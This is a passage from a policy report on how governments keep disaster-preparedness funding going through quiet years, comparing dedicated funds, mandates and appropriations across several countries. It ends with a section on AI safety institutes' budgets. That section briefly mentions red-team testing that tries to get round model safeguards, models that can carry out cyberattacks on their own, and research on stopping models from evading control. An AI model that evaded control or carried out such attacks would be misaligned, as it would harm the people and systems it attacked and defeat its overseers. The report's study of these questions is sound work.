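The gaps between those earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The forecast allowed 27 years, but one of the five gaps had already been longer. The scientists had explained the 32-year gap by supposing that the 1934 earthquake came ten years early, which made the record look far more regular. They may have been right that strain builds up on a fault and raises the yearly chance of an earthquake, but six events were too few to determine the timing.

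The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one. USGS and the state had installed instruments throughout the valley, and after the forecast failed, a review panel had recommended keeping them running. The instruments recorded the earthquake in great detail, and the data showed no clear warning sign beforehand. If funding had ended when the forecast failed in 1993, scientists would not have collected most of this evidence.

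### The research behind the codes

Building codes stay in force without a yearly vote, but the research that improves them depends on yearly funding votes. In the United States, that research comes largely from the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program (NEHRP), which Congress set up in 1977 with earthquake prediction as one of its aims. USGS maps the hazard and runs the sensors, the National Science Foundation funds basic research, the National Institute of Standards and Technology leads the programme and studies buildings, and FEMA helps turn the results into recommended rules. The bodies that write model codes draw on those rules, and states and cities decide whether to adopt the model codes.

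Congress last renewed the programme in 2018, authorising about $152 million a year through fiscal 2023, including $83 million for USGS. After the authorisation lapsed in September 2023, the agencies continued on annual appropriations, as the medical stockpile's managers did when their own law lapsed the same month. Senators introduced bills to renew the earthquake programme in 2024 and 2025.

If Congress stopped paying for NEHRP, builders would still have to follow the codes already in force. At first, the hazard maps and design rules would stop improving, and few voters would notice. A state can also choose to stop updating its code. In 2025 California froze most changes to its residential building standards until 2031 to hold down housing costs, with exceptions for emergencies. New houses there must still meet the existing earthquake rules.

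## Do dedicated funds keep preparedness paid for over decades?

Building codes stay paid for because the law makes owners pay. Governments use dedicated funds to try to provide equally steady money for things that many people pay for together, such as fuel stores, sea dikes and disaster insurance. Four countries have kept such funds going through long quiet periods.

| Fund | Source of money | Yearly income | Balance | Who spends it |
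|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, National Emergency Supply Fund | Fee on electricity use | About €66 million (2026) | €2.1 billion, mostly goods in store | A state agency, within aims set by the government |
| Switzerland, guarantee funds | Charges on importers and first sellers of essential goods | About CHF 190 million (2025) | About CHF 530 million | Industry associations, under federal supervision |
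| Netherlands, Delta Fund | General taxes | About €1.1 billion, averaged to 2050 | No reserve; 2025 ended with an overspend | The infrastructure ministry, with a yearly vote in parliament |
| New Zealand, Natural Hazard Fund | Levy on home insurance | NZ$947 million (2025/26) | About NZ$670 million | A state insurer, the Natural Hazards Commission |

The Finnish balance comes from the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025). The Swiss figures come from the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). They are totals for five separate funds, and the income includes loan repayments and investment returns as well as levies. New Zealand's income is a forecast from the Natural Hazards Commission's *Statement of Performance Expectations 2026/27* (2026).

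Turkey spent its "earthquake tax" on other things, Mexico abolished its disaster fund, and the US Congress has repeatedly cut a public health fund to pay for something else. Each arrangement was similar to one of the four funds that lasted, so comparing them shows which legal details mattered.

### Finland's electricity fee and Turkey's phone tax

Finland and Turkey both raise money through household bills. Finnish network companies collect the stockpile fee along with the electricity tax and pass it to the state, as the network company Caruna explains in *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*. By law the fee goes to the National Emergency Supply Fund, which is outside the state budget. If the government agrees, the National Emergency Supply Agency can borrow up to €600 million for the fund, so it can start buying in a crisis without waiting for a supplementary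 budget.

In August 1999 an earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people. That November the Turkish parliament imposed several temporary taxes to help pay for the damage, including a charge on mobile phone bills. The government later made the phone charge permanent, and Turks came to call it the earthquake tax. By the 2023 earthquakes it had raised an estimated 88 billion lira. In 2011, after an earthquake near the city of Van, the finance minister said the government had spent the money on roads, railways, health and education, among other things.

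The Turkish treasury could do this because parliament had created a tax but no fund, so the receipts went into the general budget, as did the fees from the later building amnesty. Finnish law names the account that receives the fee and what the money may be spent on, so a minister who wants to use it for roads has to change the law first.

That has protected the Finnish fund from other ministries' road projects, but not from inflation. The National Audit Office found that the fee's yearly revenue had almost halved in real terms since the early 2000s. Finnish prices rose by about half in that time, so a fee that raised the same number of euros every year would have lost a third of its value. The rest of the fall came from lower receipts, probably because Finns were burning less of the taxed fuel. The fee no longer covers the cost of storage, and the agency has relied on returns from the fund's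 assets, which have also fallen.

Other ministries have also drawn on the fund. The government's decision on stockpiling aims assigns duties to each ministry without estimating their cost. Some agencies set aside nothing for critical work, and the supply agency then paid for it. The auditors found that it had covered the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre, and they doubted that it should have helped fund the emergency services' radio network without first examining the matter more closely. These are all forms of preparedness, so the diversion was much milder than Turkey's, but it left less for the stockpile.

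A fund can have money and still hold poor stock. In March 2020 Finland opened stores it had built up around the 2009 influenza pandemic, and its hospitals received masks while much of Europe was running out. But many of the masks had expired and some were in poor condition. Finland's stockpiling agency then spent millions of euros on new masks from China, some of which proved unfit for hospitals, and its chief executive lost his job. Auditors found that the agency has since improved its storage methods, but that unclear responsibilities between authorities had led to badly timed purchases.

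### New Zealand's levy and Mexico's FONDEN

New Zealand set up its scheme in the 1940s, after many houses damaged in the 1942 earthquakes went unrepaired. Anyone who insures a home against fire pays a levy and receives public cover against earthquakes, landslides and some other hazards. The levy stayed at 5 cents per NZ$100 of cover until 2012. Few large earthquakes struck towns in that time, and by 2010 the fund held roughly NZ$6 billion, which no government had spent on anything else.

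The Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 emptied the fund. Claims came to more than NZ$10 billion, and reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, paid only part of them. Another large earthquake, at Kaikōura in 2016, delayed the rebuilding of the fund. The balance in the table comes from the commission's February 2026 announcement, which Scoop published as *Natural Hazards Commission To Strengthen Financial Resilience Of Natural Hazards Fund*.

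The fund survived in law because the Crown is legally required to cover any shortfall. A minister who took NZ$100 million out of it would gain little, because homeowners would still be entitled to the same payments and the Crown would have to replace the money after the next earthquake.

Mexico's Natural Disaster Fund (FONDEN) also paid mainly for repairs. It began in the late 1990s and rebuilt roads, schools, hospitals and the homes of poor families. Its money came from the general budget, and a 2006 law required the government to set aside at least 0.4 per cent of most federal spending each year for disasters, in practice about $800 million. A trust held the unspent money for later years, and written rules determined when a state qualified for help and what share of the cost it had to pay.

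This was close to the arrangement that Clarke and Dercon recommend in *Dull Disasters?* (2016): a plan agreed before the disaster, a fast way of making decisions, and finance on standby. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador argued that public trusts were opaque and corrupt, and in October 2020 Congress abolished 109 of them, including FONDEN. The treasury recovered the roughly 68 billion pesos (about $3 billion) they held. The government finished winding FONDEN up in 2021.

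Mexico still includes disaster money in its annual budget, but it no longer has the trust that held unspent money from quiet years or the rules that set what states would receive. When Hurricane Otis wrecked Acapulco in October 2023, the government drew up a recovery package for that disaster.

Both countries could change their funds by ordinary law, but New Zealand's homeowners hold insurance that they have paid for. A legislature that closed the fund would have to cancel the cover or pay the claims some other way. Mexico's states had only eligibility rules, which disappeared along with the trust. Mexicans had also paid through general taxes, so nobody could see a contribution on a bill and ask where it had gone.

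New Zealand's Crown guarantee lets ministers leave the levy too low without putting any homeowner's claim at risk. The New Zealand Government's *Funding and Risk Management Statement for Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tu Ake* records the minister's admission that the present rate of 16 cents is too low to cover long-term costs, and the decision to keep it. According to *The gap nobody wants to talk about*, from B2B News, a January 2026 Cabinet paper estimated that the rate needed to be 24 cents and that 16 cents had a 38 per cent chance of being enough over five years.

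A levy of 24 cents would raise the maximum annual charge on one home from about NZ$550 to NZ$828. The government postponed the increase until after the 2026 election because private premiums were already rising. New Zealand Treasury's *Insurance affordability future work options* (2026) confirms that neither the levy nor the limit on cover will change until at least mid-2027. B2B News also reports that the commission must pay the first NZ$2.1 billion of claims before its reinsurance applies. The fund holds NZ$670 million, so taxpayers could have to cover about NZ$1.4 billion after one large earthquake.

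New Zealand's fund is also weak evidence about preparedness, because it mostly pays for relief. Of the NZ$947 million of levy income in 2025/26, the commission expected to spend NZ$448 million on reinsurance and about NZ$13 million, or 1.4 per cent, on research and resilience. The research supports the hazard maps and models that planners use, but owners who bolt their houses to the foundations get no discount on the levy. Saving for repairs is easier to arrange than saving for prevention. Mexico's separate prevention fund received about $25 million a year when FONDEN was receiving $800 million.

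### Dutch dikes and the American prevention fund

The Dutch Delta Fund and the US Prevention and Public Health Fund both pay for prevention with money from general taxes, and the laws behind them promised that money many years ahead.

The 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the country has had none on that scale since. The Dutch designed their present system in a quiet period, after a commission warned in 2008 that rising seas would make the old defences inadequate. The Delta Act took effect in 2012 and created an independent delta commissioner, who proposes a programme of work to the government every year. The Delta Fund followed in 2013. The government extends the fund from time to time, and in 2016 it added two years, according to the Delta Programme Commissioner's *Delta Fund continued up to and including 2030* (2016).

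The law also limits the yearly chance that each stretch of the main dikes will fail. The limit is strictest where a flood would kill the most people or do the most damage, and in some places it is 1 in 10,000 or less. All the main dikes have to meet these limits by 2050. Most belong to the 21 water boards, elected bodies whose history goes back to the Middle Ages. The boards levy their own taxes, which bring in roughly €4 billion a year and also pay for treating sewage. For large dike improvements, the boards together pay half the cost and the Delta Fund pays the other half.

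Congress created the American fund in 2010 through the Affordable Care Act, a health reform law. It pays for vaccination, disease surveillance, laboratories and anti-smoking campaigns. Its appropriation was permanent, so that no later Congress would need to vote for the money, and was due to rise to $2 billion a year from fiscal 2015. In 2012 Congress cut the planned total by $6.25 billion, partly to avoid cutting the fees that Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. In 2013 the Obama administration used about $450 million, nearly half of that year's money, to set up the new insurance marketplaces. Congress took another $3.5 billion in 2016 to help pay for a medical research law, and $1.35 billion in 2018.

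The appropriation's permanence made it an easy target for cuts. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's cost by comparing it with spending under existing law. Cutting a programme with $2 billion promised for every future year therefore counts as savings, which legislators can use to pay for new spending elsewhere. Congress similarly moved money from BioShield's ten-year appropriation to other programmes.

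The American law promised a sum but required no result, so Congress could halve the sum without breaking any rule about how many children should be vaccinated or how many laboratories should be open. In the Netherlands, the water boards keep the same legal duty after a cut, and the commissioner reports the gap to parliament and the public. A legal target alone would not be enough, since NASA had one for its asteroid search and received almost no money for it. The Dutch target applies to bodies that own the dikes and can raise taxes.

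The Delta Programme Commissioner's reports show a growing gap between budget and cost. *Delta Fund* forecasts that €27.4 billion will be available until 2050, against a need of €30.8 billion. In the 2026 programme, the commissioner puts the budget at €29 billion and the cost at €38 billion, mainly because more dikes need work than planners had thought. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for the country to at least double its spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing, which is now about €11 billion a year, or 1 per cent of national output (DutchNews, 2026).

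The finance ministry can also reduce what the Delta Fund can spend without changing the law. The Dutch government recently moved about €225 million of the fund's money from 2027 to 2026. It told parliament that withheld compensation for rising prices, earlier postponements and cost overruns had left too little cash for the planned work. Voters would struggle to notice such small, technical steps.

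### Switzerland keeps the money in private hands

Swiss companies that import or first sell more than a minimum amount of certain goods, including petrol, wheat, fertiliser and some medicines, must keep a reserve of them. Most reserves must cover three or four months of normal demand. The companies own the goods and rotate them through their usual sales channels. According to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*, around 280 companies held such stocks at the end of 2025.

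Each industry runs a guarantee fund that repays its members for storage costs and for losses when prices fall. The petroleum industry's organisation dates from 1932. The funds collect a charge on imports or on the first sale in Switzerland, which consumers pay through the price of the goods. The system cost about CHF 13 per resident in 2022, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023). The state also guarantees bank loans to the companies that hold the stock. These loans stood at CHF 132 million at the end of 2025, and the state has lost nothing on them in recent years.

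The guarantee funds hold private money in separate accounts, and it may serve only one purpose. The money belongs to neither the member companies nor the federal government, so a finance minister cannot move it to another programme. The Federal Office checks that the charges are reasonable. In 2025 the Federal Office and the industry organisations carried out 832 inspections and found 19 breaches.

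The cost still fell during the quiet years, from CHF 307 million in 1995 to CHF 116 million in 2022. The government had cut the required stocks of oil and food and shortened the list of goods, and low interest rates made storage cheaper. Some of the cuts were reasonable, since the Swiss now use less heating oil. But a government that does not pay for a stockpile can reduce its cost by cutting the requirement. A 2018 strategy proposed food reserves that would last until the next growing season, for up to a year if necessary, but at the end of 2025 the targets were still three to four months.

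Between 2019 and 2022 officials released medicines from the reserves 416 times to fill gaps in supply. But the reserves can fall behind demand. Swissinfo reported in 2026 that aviation fuel stocks would last 72 days instead of the required 90. The target depends on average sales over the previous three years, which rose quickly after the pandemic. Swissinfo also reported that new importers normally have three years to build up their share.

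The best-known Swiss failure involved ethanol, the alcohol in most hand disinfectants, which was outside the system. Until the end of 2018 a state-owned company, Alcosuisse, held a monopoly on importing it. Alcosuisse kept about three months' supply, or 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes, mainly to smooth out its own sales. No law required that stock. When the government sold Alcosuisse in 2018 and opened the market to competition, the company ran the reserve down, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Ethanolpflichtlagerverordnung*.

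Covid-19 arrived just over a year later. Ethanol sales rose by up to 65 per cent, but supply still fell short of demand. Officials let producers use wine, spirits and fruit to make disinfectant for use outside hospitals. Alcosuisse's tanks still held about two months' normal supply at the start of the pandemic, and without it some factories might have had to stop production. In October 2020 the government paid a private company to rebuild a reserve of 6,000 tonnes, with storage costs capped at CHF 465,000 a year, or about five centimes per resident.

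Petrol importers had kept their reserves in 2018 because the law required them to, regardless of who owned the company, whereas the ethanol reserve had depended on the business habits of a single owner. The government planned to bring ethanol into the compulsory system from 2022, but at the end of 2025 the reserve was still held under a contract, and taxpayers were paying for storage.

### The finance ministry's case against earmarking

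Finance ministries generally dislike earmarked levies, mainly because the amount raised is not tied to the amount needed. Finland's revenue from fuel fees fell as the country burned less fuel, while the war in Ukraine was making its security worse. In Switzerland, the petroleum industry's guarantee fund had built up such large reserves that it stopped charging for petrol in 2024, while the fund for cooking oils and fats had a shortfall that its industry had to cover. With an ordinary budget, the government could have moved money from one to the other.

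Earmarking can also weaken scrutiny, because a fund with its own income does not have to compete for budget money as ministries do. Finland's auditors found that the agency's chief executive had come to control most decisions about the fund's companies, and that the ministry in charge received no regular reports on the risks the companies were taking.

A third difficulty is that an earmark may not increase total spending. Suppose a government spends €100 million a year on disease control from general taxes and introduces a levy that raises €60 million for the same purpose. If it then cuts the general tax funding to €40 million, total spending is still €100 million, although the levy looks like new protection. Congress did something like this with the prevention fund. By 2017 the fund supplied about 12 per cent of the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public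 health agency, and much of that money went to programmes that annual appropriations had previously paid for.

When insurers proposed replacing the levy that pays for New Zealand's firefighters with one for reducing natural hazards, Finance Minister Nicola Willis replied that a dedicated levy is unnecessary if the government invests prudently in infrastructure (Cueto, *Willis questions need for insurance levy overhaul*). Ministers also worry that every charge on insurance policies pushes some households to go without cover.

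The weakness of Willis's argument is that it depends on a condition governments seem rarely to meet. B2B News cites research for the insurer IAG, which found that 97 per cent of New Zealand's public spending on natural hazards goes to response and recovery and 3 per cent to reducing the risk. IAG has an interest in that conclusion because insurers gain when the state prevents damage, but the split is almost the same as the American one between 1985 and 2010. Governments without an earmark can move money to whichever danger is most pressing, but in practice they have moved very little to prevention.

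The objection is stronger for relief than for preparedness. A state with good credit can borrow after an earthquake, as New Zealand could have done in 2011 even without a fund, so it gains little from holding a large cash reserve while paying interest on its debts. But if it waits until an outbreak or flood to borrow, it will be too late to manufacture the antibiotics or raise the dikes it needs.

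Several of the ministry's other complaints concern design flaws that legislators can correct. They can tie the rate to prices, which would have prevented part of the fall in Finland, and define the permitted uses narrowly, as the Finnish auditors recommended. They can also mandate regular public reviews, as New Zealand did in a 2023 law that requires the government to publish a statement on the scheme's finances at least every five years (Natural Hazards Commission, *Funding and Risk Management Statement 2024–2029*, 2024).

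New Zealand's review worked as intended. It produced an official estimate of the right levy and showed the public how far the current levy falls short, but ministers kept the old rate. A review can force a government to disclose that a fund is too small, but the government still has to decide to raise the levy.

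## Which funding designs lasted, and why?

Several designs, including dedicated funds, have sustained preparedness funding through quiet years, though some dedicated funds failed. The table compares fifteen arrangements. The quiet period is the longest time an arrangement existed without a serious event of the kind it covers. Most of the quiet-period figures are approximate.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Legal form | Who can stop the money | Longest quiet period | Did funding hold? | Did it work when needed? |
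|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA asteroid defence | Taxpayers | Annual appropriation | Congress or the White House, every year | 15 years | Yes, after a delay | Found 2024 YR4; no real deflection yet |
| US medical stockpile | Taxpayers | Annual appropriation | Congress, every year | 10 years | Roughly | Fast in 2001; short of masks in 2020 |
| Project BioShield, 2004–2013 | Taxpayers | Advance appropriation | Any later Congress | 10 years | Lost 40% | First large contract failed; others delivered |
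| US prevention fund | Taxpayers | Permanent appropriation | Any later Congress | 10 years | No | Hard to separate from other health money |
| BRIC grants | Taxpayers | Share of disaster aid, plus advance money | The White House, until a court intervened | None | Stopped for almost a year | Few finished projects |
| France's EPRUS | Taxpayers and health insurance | State agency | Health ministry | 10 years | No | No, most old masks were unusable |
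| US grid standard | Electricity customers | Mandate | FERC or Congress | 12 years | Yes, and FERC tightened it | Yes in 2024, an easy test |
| California school law | School districts | Mandate | State legislature | Under 20 years | Yes | Yes, short of a magnitude 8 |
| Japan's 1981 code | Builders and buyers | Mandate | Parliament | Under 10 years | Yes | Yes, at Kobe |
| New Zealand's strengthening law | Building owners | Mandate with deadlines | Parliament | 10 years | No | Untested |
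| Finland's supply fund | Electricity users | Levy and dedicated fund | Parliament, by a new law | 10 years | Yes, but inflation eroded it | Partly, as many masks had expired |
| Swiss compulsory stocks | Consumers, through prices | Mandate and industry funds | Government, by cutting the required stock | Decades | Yes, at a falling level | Yes for medicines |
| Dutch dikes | Taxpayers and water board ratepayers | Legal standard and dedicated fund | Parliament, for the national half | 73 years | Yes, but below need | Yes so far |
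| New Zealand's insurance levy | Insured homeowners | Levy and dedicated fund | Parliament | Decades | Yes, until claims emptied it | Yes, but mostly as relief |
| Mexico's FONDEN | Taxpayers | Trust with a budget minimum | Congress | None | No | Gone before Acapulco needed it |

Funding lasted best where a law required someone outside the treasury to achieve a physical result and gave them a way to cover the cost. American grid owners, Japanese builders, Swiss importers and Dutch water boards all worked under such laws. New Zealand's building owners and, in 2005, NASA had a duty but no new money to meet it.

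### Funded but not ready

The last two columns often differ, partly because a steady budget can buy the wrong things. The US stockpile received a similar sum every year for fifteen years and spent most of its product money on countermeasures for anthrax and smallpox. Britain built its stockpile for influenza.

Some kinds of protection also last longer than others. A Californian school built to the state's rules in 1960 would still protect its pupils if the state closed the inspection office, but a mask bought in 2006 was useless by 2020. Perishable supplies need steady funding and regular checks, and Finland had the funding but not the checks. For asteroids and solar storms, nobody yet knows how well the protection works, because the worst event has not happened.

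The disaster researchers Schlegelmilch and Carlin (2023), in *Catastrophic Incentives*, blame the way institutions reward people. They studied how government, business, charities and universities handled twenty years of disasters, mainly in the United States, from the attacks of September 2001 to Covid-19. Schlegelmilch told Columbia News, in *How Big Institutions Stymie Disaster Response, and What to Do About It*, that career rewards, outside demands and the need to stay solvent favour short-term fixes over less visible, lasting changes. Donors, for example, would rather pay for response than preparedness. After a failure, institutions tend to fix only the problem it exposed. Similarly, during Covid-19 the US stockpile bought N95 masks in bulk without money to replace them later.

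Schlegelmilch also thinks the country is better prepared for every kind of disaster than it was twenty years ago, but less prepared than it should be for what it has spent. Because the book studies disasters, it will tend to miss preparations that worked quietly, so its method is better suited to arguing about motives than to measuring them.

A dedicated fund can also secure a commitment without holding the money to pay for it. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), Patashnik finds that US federal trust funds, which are dedicated to long-term commitments such as pensions and roads, made politicians honour those commitments but did not set aside the real resources to pay for them. The Highway Trust Fund, which draws on fuel taxes, ran out of money in September 2008. Congress immediately added $8 billion from general taxes, and another $135.6 billion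 over the next decade, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Ten Years of Highway Trust Fund Bankruptcy* (2018). New Zealand's government also backs its insurance fund this way, which is enough for relief but not for preparedness.

### Survivors, rich countries and small numbers

Fifteen cases are too few to tell six explanations apart, especially when most of the lasting arrangements have several of the features. Larger studies of ordinary programmes at least show how often Congress changes or ends one. Christopher Berry and William Howell examined all 2,059 federal programmes that the United States created between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being changed or ended, and a 1 per cent chance of being ended. Over the decade, those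 chances add up to 34 to 40 per cent and about 10 per cent respectively. The risk then falls as interest groups and officials gather around the programme.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, which covers US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997, finds that the risk of closure does not simply fall with age. It argues that this is because politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn how well it performs.

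The old funding arrangements that still exist are only some of those that were created. Patashnik told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that people call government programmes immortal because they see the ones that lasted. A list of dedicated funds that survived or failed would also leave out those that were proposed but never created. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* recounts that in 1980 Congress taxed the oil industry's windfall profits but refused to reserve the money for an Energy Security Trust Fund, although 85 per cent of people in a Harris survey liked the idea.

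Wealth and memory of disaster could also explain much of the table. The Netherlands, Japan, California and New Zealand are rich, and each built its arrangement after a flood or earthquake, or in fear of the next. They might have paid for protection under almost any law. Comparing schemes within one country helps separate the effect of funding design from these factors. New Zealand has kept its insurance levy since the 1940s but undid much of its strengthening law after ten years. Swiss petrol importers kept their reserves after 2018, while the ethanol company ran its stock down. The Swiss comparison is stronger evidence because the two New Zealand schemes differed greatly in cost per owner.

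### Money outside the annual vote

Budget rules seem to affect how long programmes last. *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes* (Kasdin, 2018) found that US programmes with permanent funding outlasted those that depend on annual appropriations. Kasdin told Grossmann that programmes with their own source of income also tended to last longer. Building codes are the best case among the four hazards, since the money never passes through a public budget.

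Popularity may explain part of this pattern, because Congress is more likely to give permanent funding to programmes that are already popular. Kasdin also found that health and science programmes ended sooner than others, and much preparedness work belongs to those two fields. Findings conflict on tax breaks, which also do not need an annual vote. Kasdin found them the most durable form of support, but *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) found that those created between 1974 and 2003 were easier to eliminate than spending programmes.

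The American prevention fund is the strongest counterexample, because Congress repeatedly took money from it even though its appropriation was permanent. *Informal Consequences of Budget Institutions in the US Congress* describes a common way of doing this, in which the appropriations committees change permanent programmes and use billions of dollars from them for projects in their own bills. GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* notes that Congress and the president can still change the law when a fund has permanent or trust fund status. The medical stockpile, by contrast, kept a fairly stable budget through fifteen years of annual votes.

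Keeping money outside government accounts has protected it better than making an appropriation permanent. It also avoids the risk that a president will withhold money Congress has approved. American courts have become more willing to hear disputes over withheld money, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), but the Supreme Court has tended to send them to the Court of Federal Claims rather than ordinary federal courts. A programme that needs a lawsuit to get its money may lose a year, as BRIC did.

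### A measurable target in law

The Dutch limits on dike failure best support the use of targets, while NASA's 2005 asteroid goal is the strongest counterexample. *Ulysses goes to Washington* (Reeves 2015) suggests why they differ. A government can always repeal its own promises, so a commitment works only if breaking it is painful. Reeves ranks independent institutions as the strongest kind of commitment, then goals, then formal advice.

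Nobody at NASA or in Congress faced a penalty when the 2020 deadline was missed, whereas a Dutch water board that falls short must still do the work. A penalty also works only if officials are willing to impose it, and they have been unwilling to close hospitals in California.

### A small charge on many people

Finnish households pay about €4 a year for the national stockpile, and the Swiss system cost about CHF 13 per resident in 2022. Few people will campaign against charges that small. Building owners did campaign against New Zealand's earthquake-strengthening law, which would have cost them an average of more than NZ$1 million a building. Patashnik told Grossmann that a policy is likely to run into trouble when its benefits are spread thinly and its early costs fall heavily on particular groups.

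An American levy on a few large payers had a similar fate. Superfund, which Congress created in 1980 to clean up abandoned toxic waste sites, drew most of its money from taxes on chemical and petroleum companies. Patashnik (2000) explains in *Superfund* that officials at the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to protect the programme from competition with other spending. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress restored them in 2021 and 2022.

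But Turkey's phone tax was also small and widely spread, so a low charge can help a tax last without ensuring that the money is spent as intended. A dedicated account helps keep the money for its purpose, and it can also make the charge easier to introduce. In experiments with representative samples of American adults, reported in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, Jacobs and Matthews (2015) found that people were more willing to pay a tax if the money went into a dedicated account. Support for a fuel tax to repair roads was also a third higher when local governments or army engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. The experiments measured opinion on a single day, so they are better evidence about winning approval for a levy than about keeping it.

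### Organised winners and organised payers

Patashnik's later book, *Reforms at Risk*, follows six American reforms that served the general public without powerful groups behind them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports the book's conclusion that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way governments make policy. In the interview with Grossmann, Patashnik adds that it helps when firms or consumers make investments that depend on the policy continuing. The Maryland laboratory that managed DART and the manufacturer of the anthrax vaccine both had that kind of stake.

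The vaccine case also shows the main risk of relying on organised beneficiaries. A supplier with a large contract helps keep a programme funded, but it has no reason to care whether the programme also buys masks. Organised beneficiaries therefore help explain why funding lasts more than why the protection works. They also cannot always prevent a cut, as the local governments that wanted BRIC grants found.

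In *The Politics of When*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2008) looks instead at the groups that have to pay. He compares how the United States and Britain prepared their state pensions for an ageing population. In 1977 and 1983 Congress imposed large costs at once to build up a reserve. The 1983 law cost workers, employers and pensioners more than half a per cent of national output in its early years. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government mostly deferred the costs by cutting future pensioners' benefits.

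Fear of voters cannot explain the difference, because Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition. Jacobs argues that organised groups look further ahead than voters do but would rather shift a future cost onto others than pay now to reduce it. In Britain, one party controlled the decision, so groups close to it could shift the cost. In the United States, power was so dispersed that the likely losers could block such a shift, and investment became the best remaining choice.

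*Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) tests a fuller version on the pension history of four countries. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) summarises Jacobs's conditions for long-term investment: politicians have some electoral safety, leaders broadly agree that the policy will pay off, and organised groups find the investment attractive enough compared with their alternatives.

The argument fits earthquake and flood rules well. New Zealand's building owners had an alternative to following the earthquake rules, since Parliament could relax them and leave the risk with tenants and passers-by, but a Dutch water board cannot shift its flood risk to another district. The argument's condition about agreement is harder to meet for hazards with no known date than for pensions, where planners can count the future pensioners. Even pension forecasts can be wrong. The 1983 reform was supposed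 to keep American pensions solvent until 2060, but recent official projections show the reserve running out in the 2030s.

### Capacity that people use every day

Swiss officials often release medicines from the compulsory reserves to fill ordinary gaps in supply. Regular use keeps the goods fresh, reveals faults early and gives pharmacists and patients a reason to value the system before a catastrophe. Patashnik similarly argues that it is much easier to build support for a pension, whose benefits people can see, than for public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease.

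But the Swiss ethanol company used its tanks every day too, and French hospitals used masks daily without keeping enough spare ones. To a manager, stock beyond normal demand looks like waste. Everyday use keeps stock from expiring, but somebody still has to require the extra quantity and check that it is there.

### An official who reports in public

The Dutch delta commissioner tells parliament every year how far the budget falls short of the work, which gives opponents of a cut evidence to cite. New Zealand's review of its insurance levy also revealed a shortfall, but ministers kept a rate they knew was too low.

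Congress has sometimes let outside experts make decisions as well as give advice. Reeves describes the commission it set up in 1988 to choose military bases for closure. The commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. This worked well enough for Congress to create three more commissions. But a board with similar powers over Medicare spending, set up in 2010, still had no members five years later, and Congress eventually abolished it.

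In *We Need to Prepare Better for Crises*, the investor Richard Hurowitz (2020) proposes a national Board of Preparation funded by a fixed share of national output that the Senate could change only with 60 votes. The Medicare board's fate suggests that granting such powers in law would not be enough to secure them, and the public may not defend them. Jacobs and Matthews found that giving budget decisions to unelected officials did little to reassure people that the government would spend their taxes well.

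Among the preparedness cases, FERC comes closest to the base-closure model because its orders on solar storms took effect without a vote in Congress, even in quiet years. It also had an advantage that no proposed board of preparation would have. The cost of its decisions was added to electricity bills, so it never competed with schools or pensions for tax money.

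## What do governments now spend on preparing for advanced AI?

Most public money for AI preparedness comes from general taxes and goes to small institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £60 million a year. Its American counterpart, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, has about $10 million. NASA's asteroid defence budget is about thirty times as large as CAISSI's.

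### What the money buys

The institutes spend much of their money on testing AI models. Their staff give a model tasks that could reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to get round its safeguards. This is slow work, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, because a model's performance depends on the software and instructions around it. Testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its working to check whether it really solved the problem and whether a flaw in the test caused any failure.

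Salaries are the largest cost. IFP puts the midpoint cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and expects senior researchers to cost more. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. These employees also brief ministers and officials, who would otherwise depend on what AI companies choose to tell them.

Incident response means having people and procedures ready in case a model causes serious harm. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISSI's duties, which include testing, guidelines, voluntary agreements with companies and representing the United States abroad, but no emergency role. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would create a larger centre with a separate directorate for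 emergencies.

In spring 2026, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends US critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

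Some of the money pays for research on safeguards, such as ways to inspect a model's inner workings or stop it from evading control. Britain's institute runs a grant scheme for this, the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million from the government and outside partners.

### Britain's plan to 2030

Britain's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The department says this will "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 16 per cent less than the £66 million did in 2025–26. Over the same years, DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than inflation, and the budget of its agency for high-risk research will rise from £184 million to £400 million.

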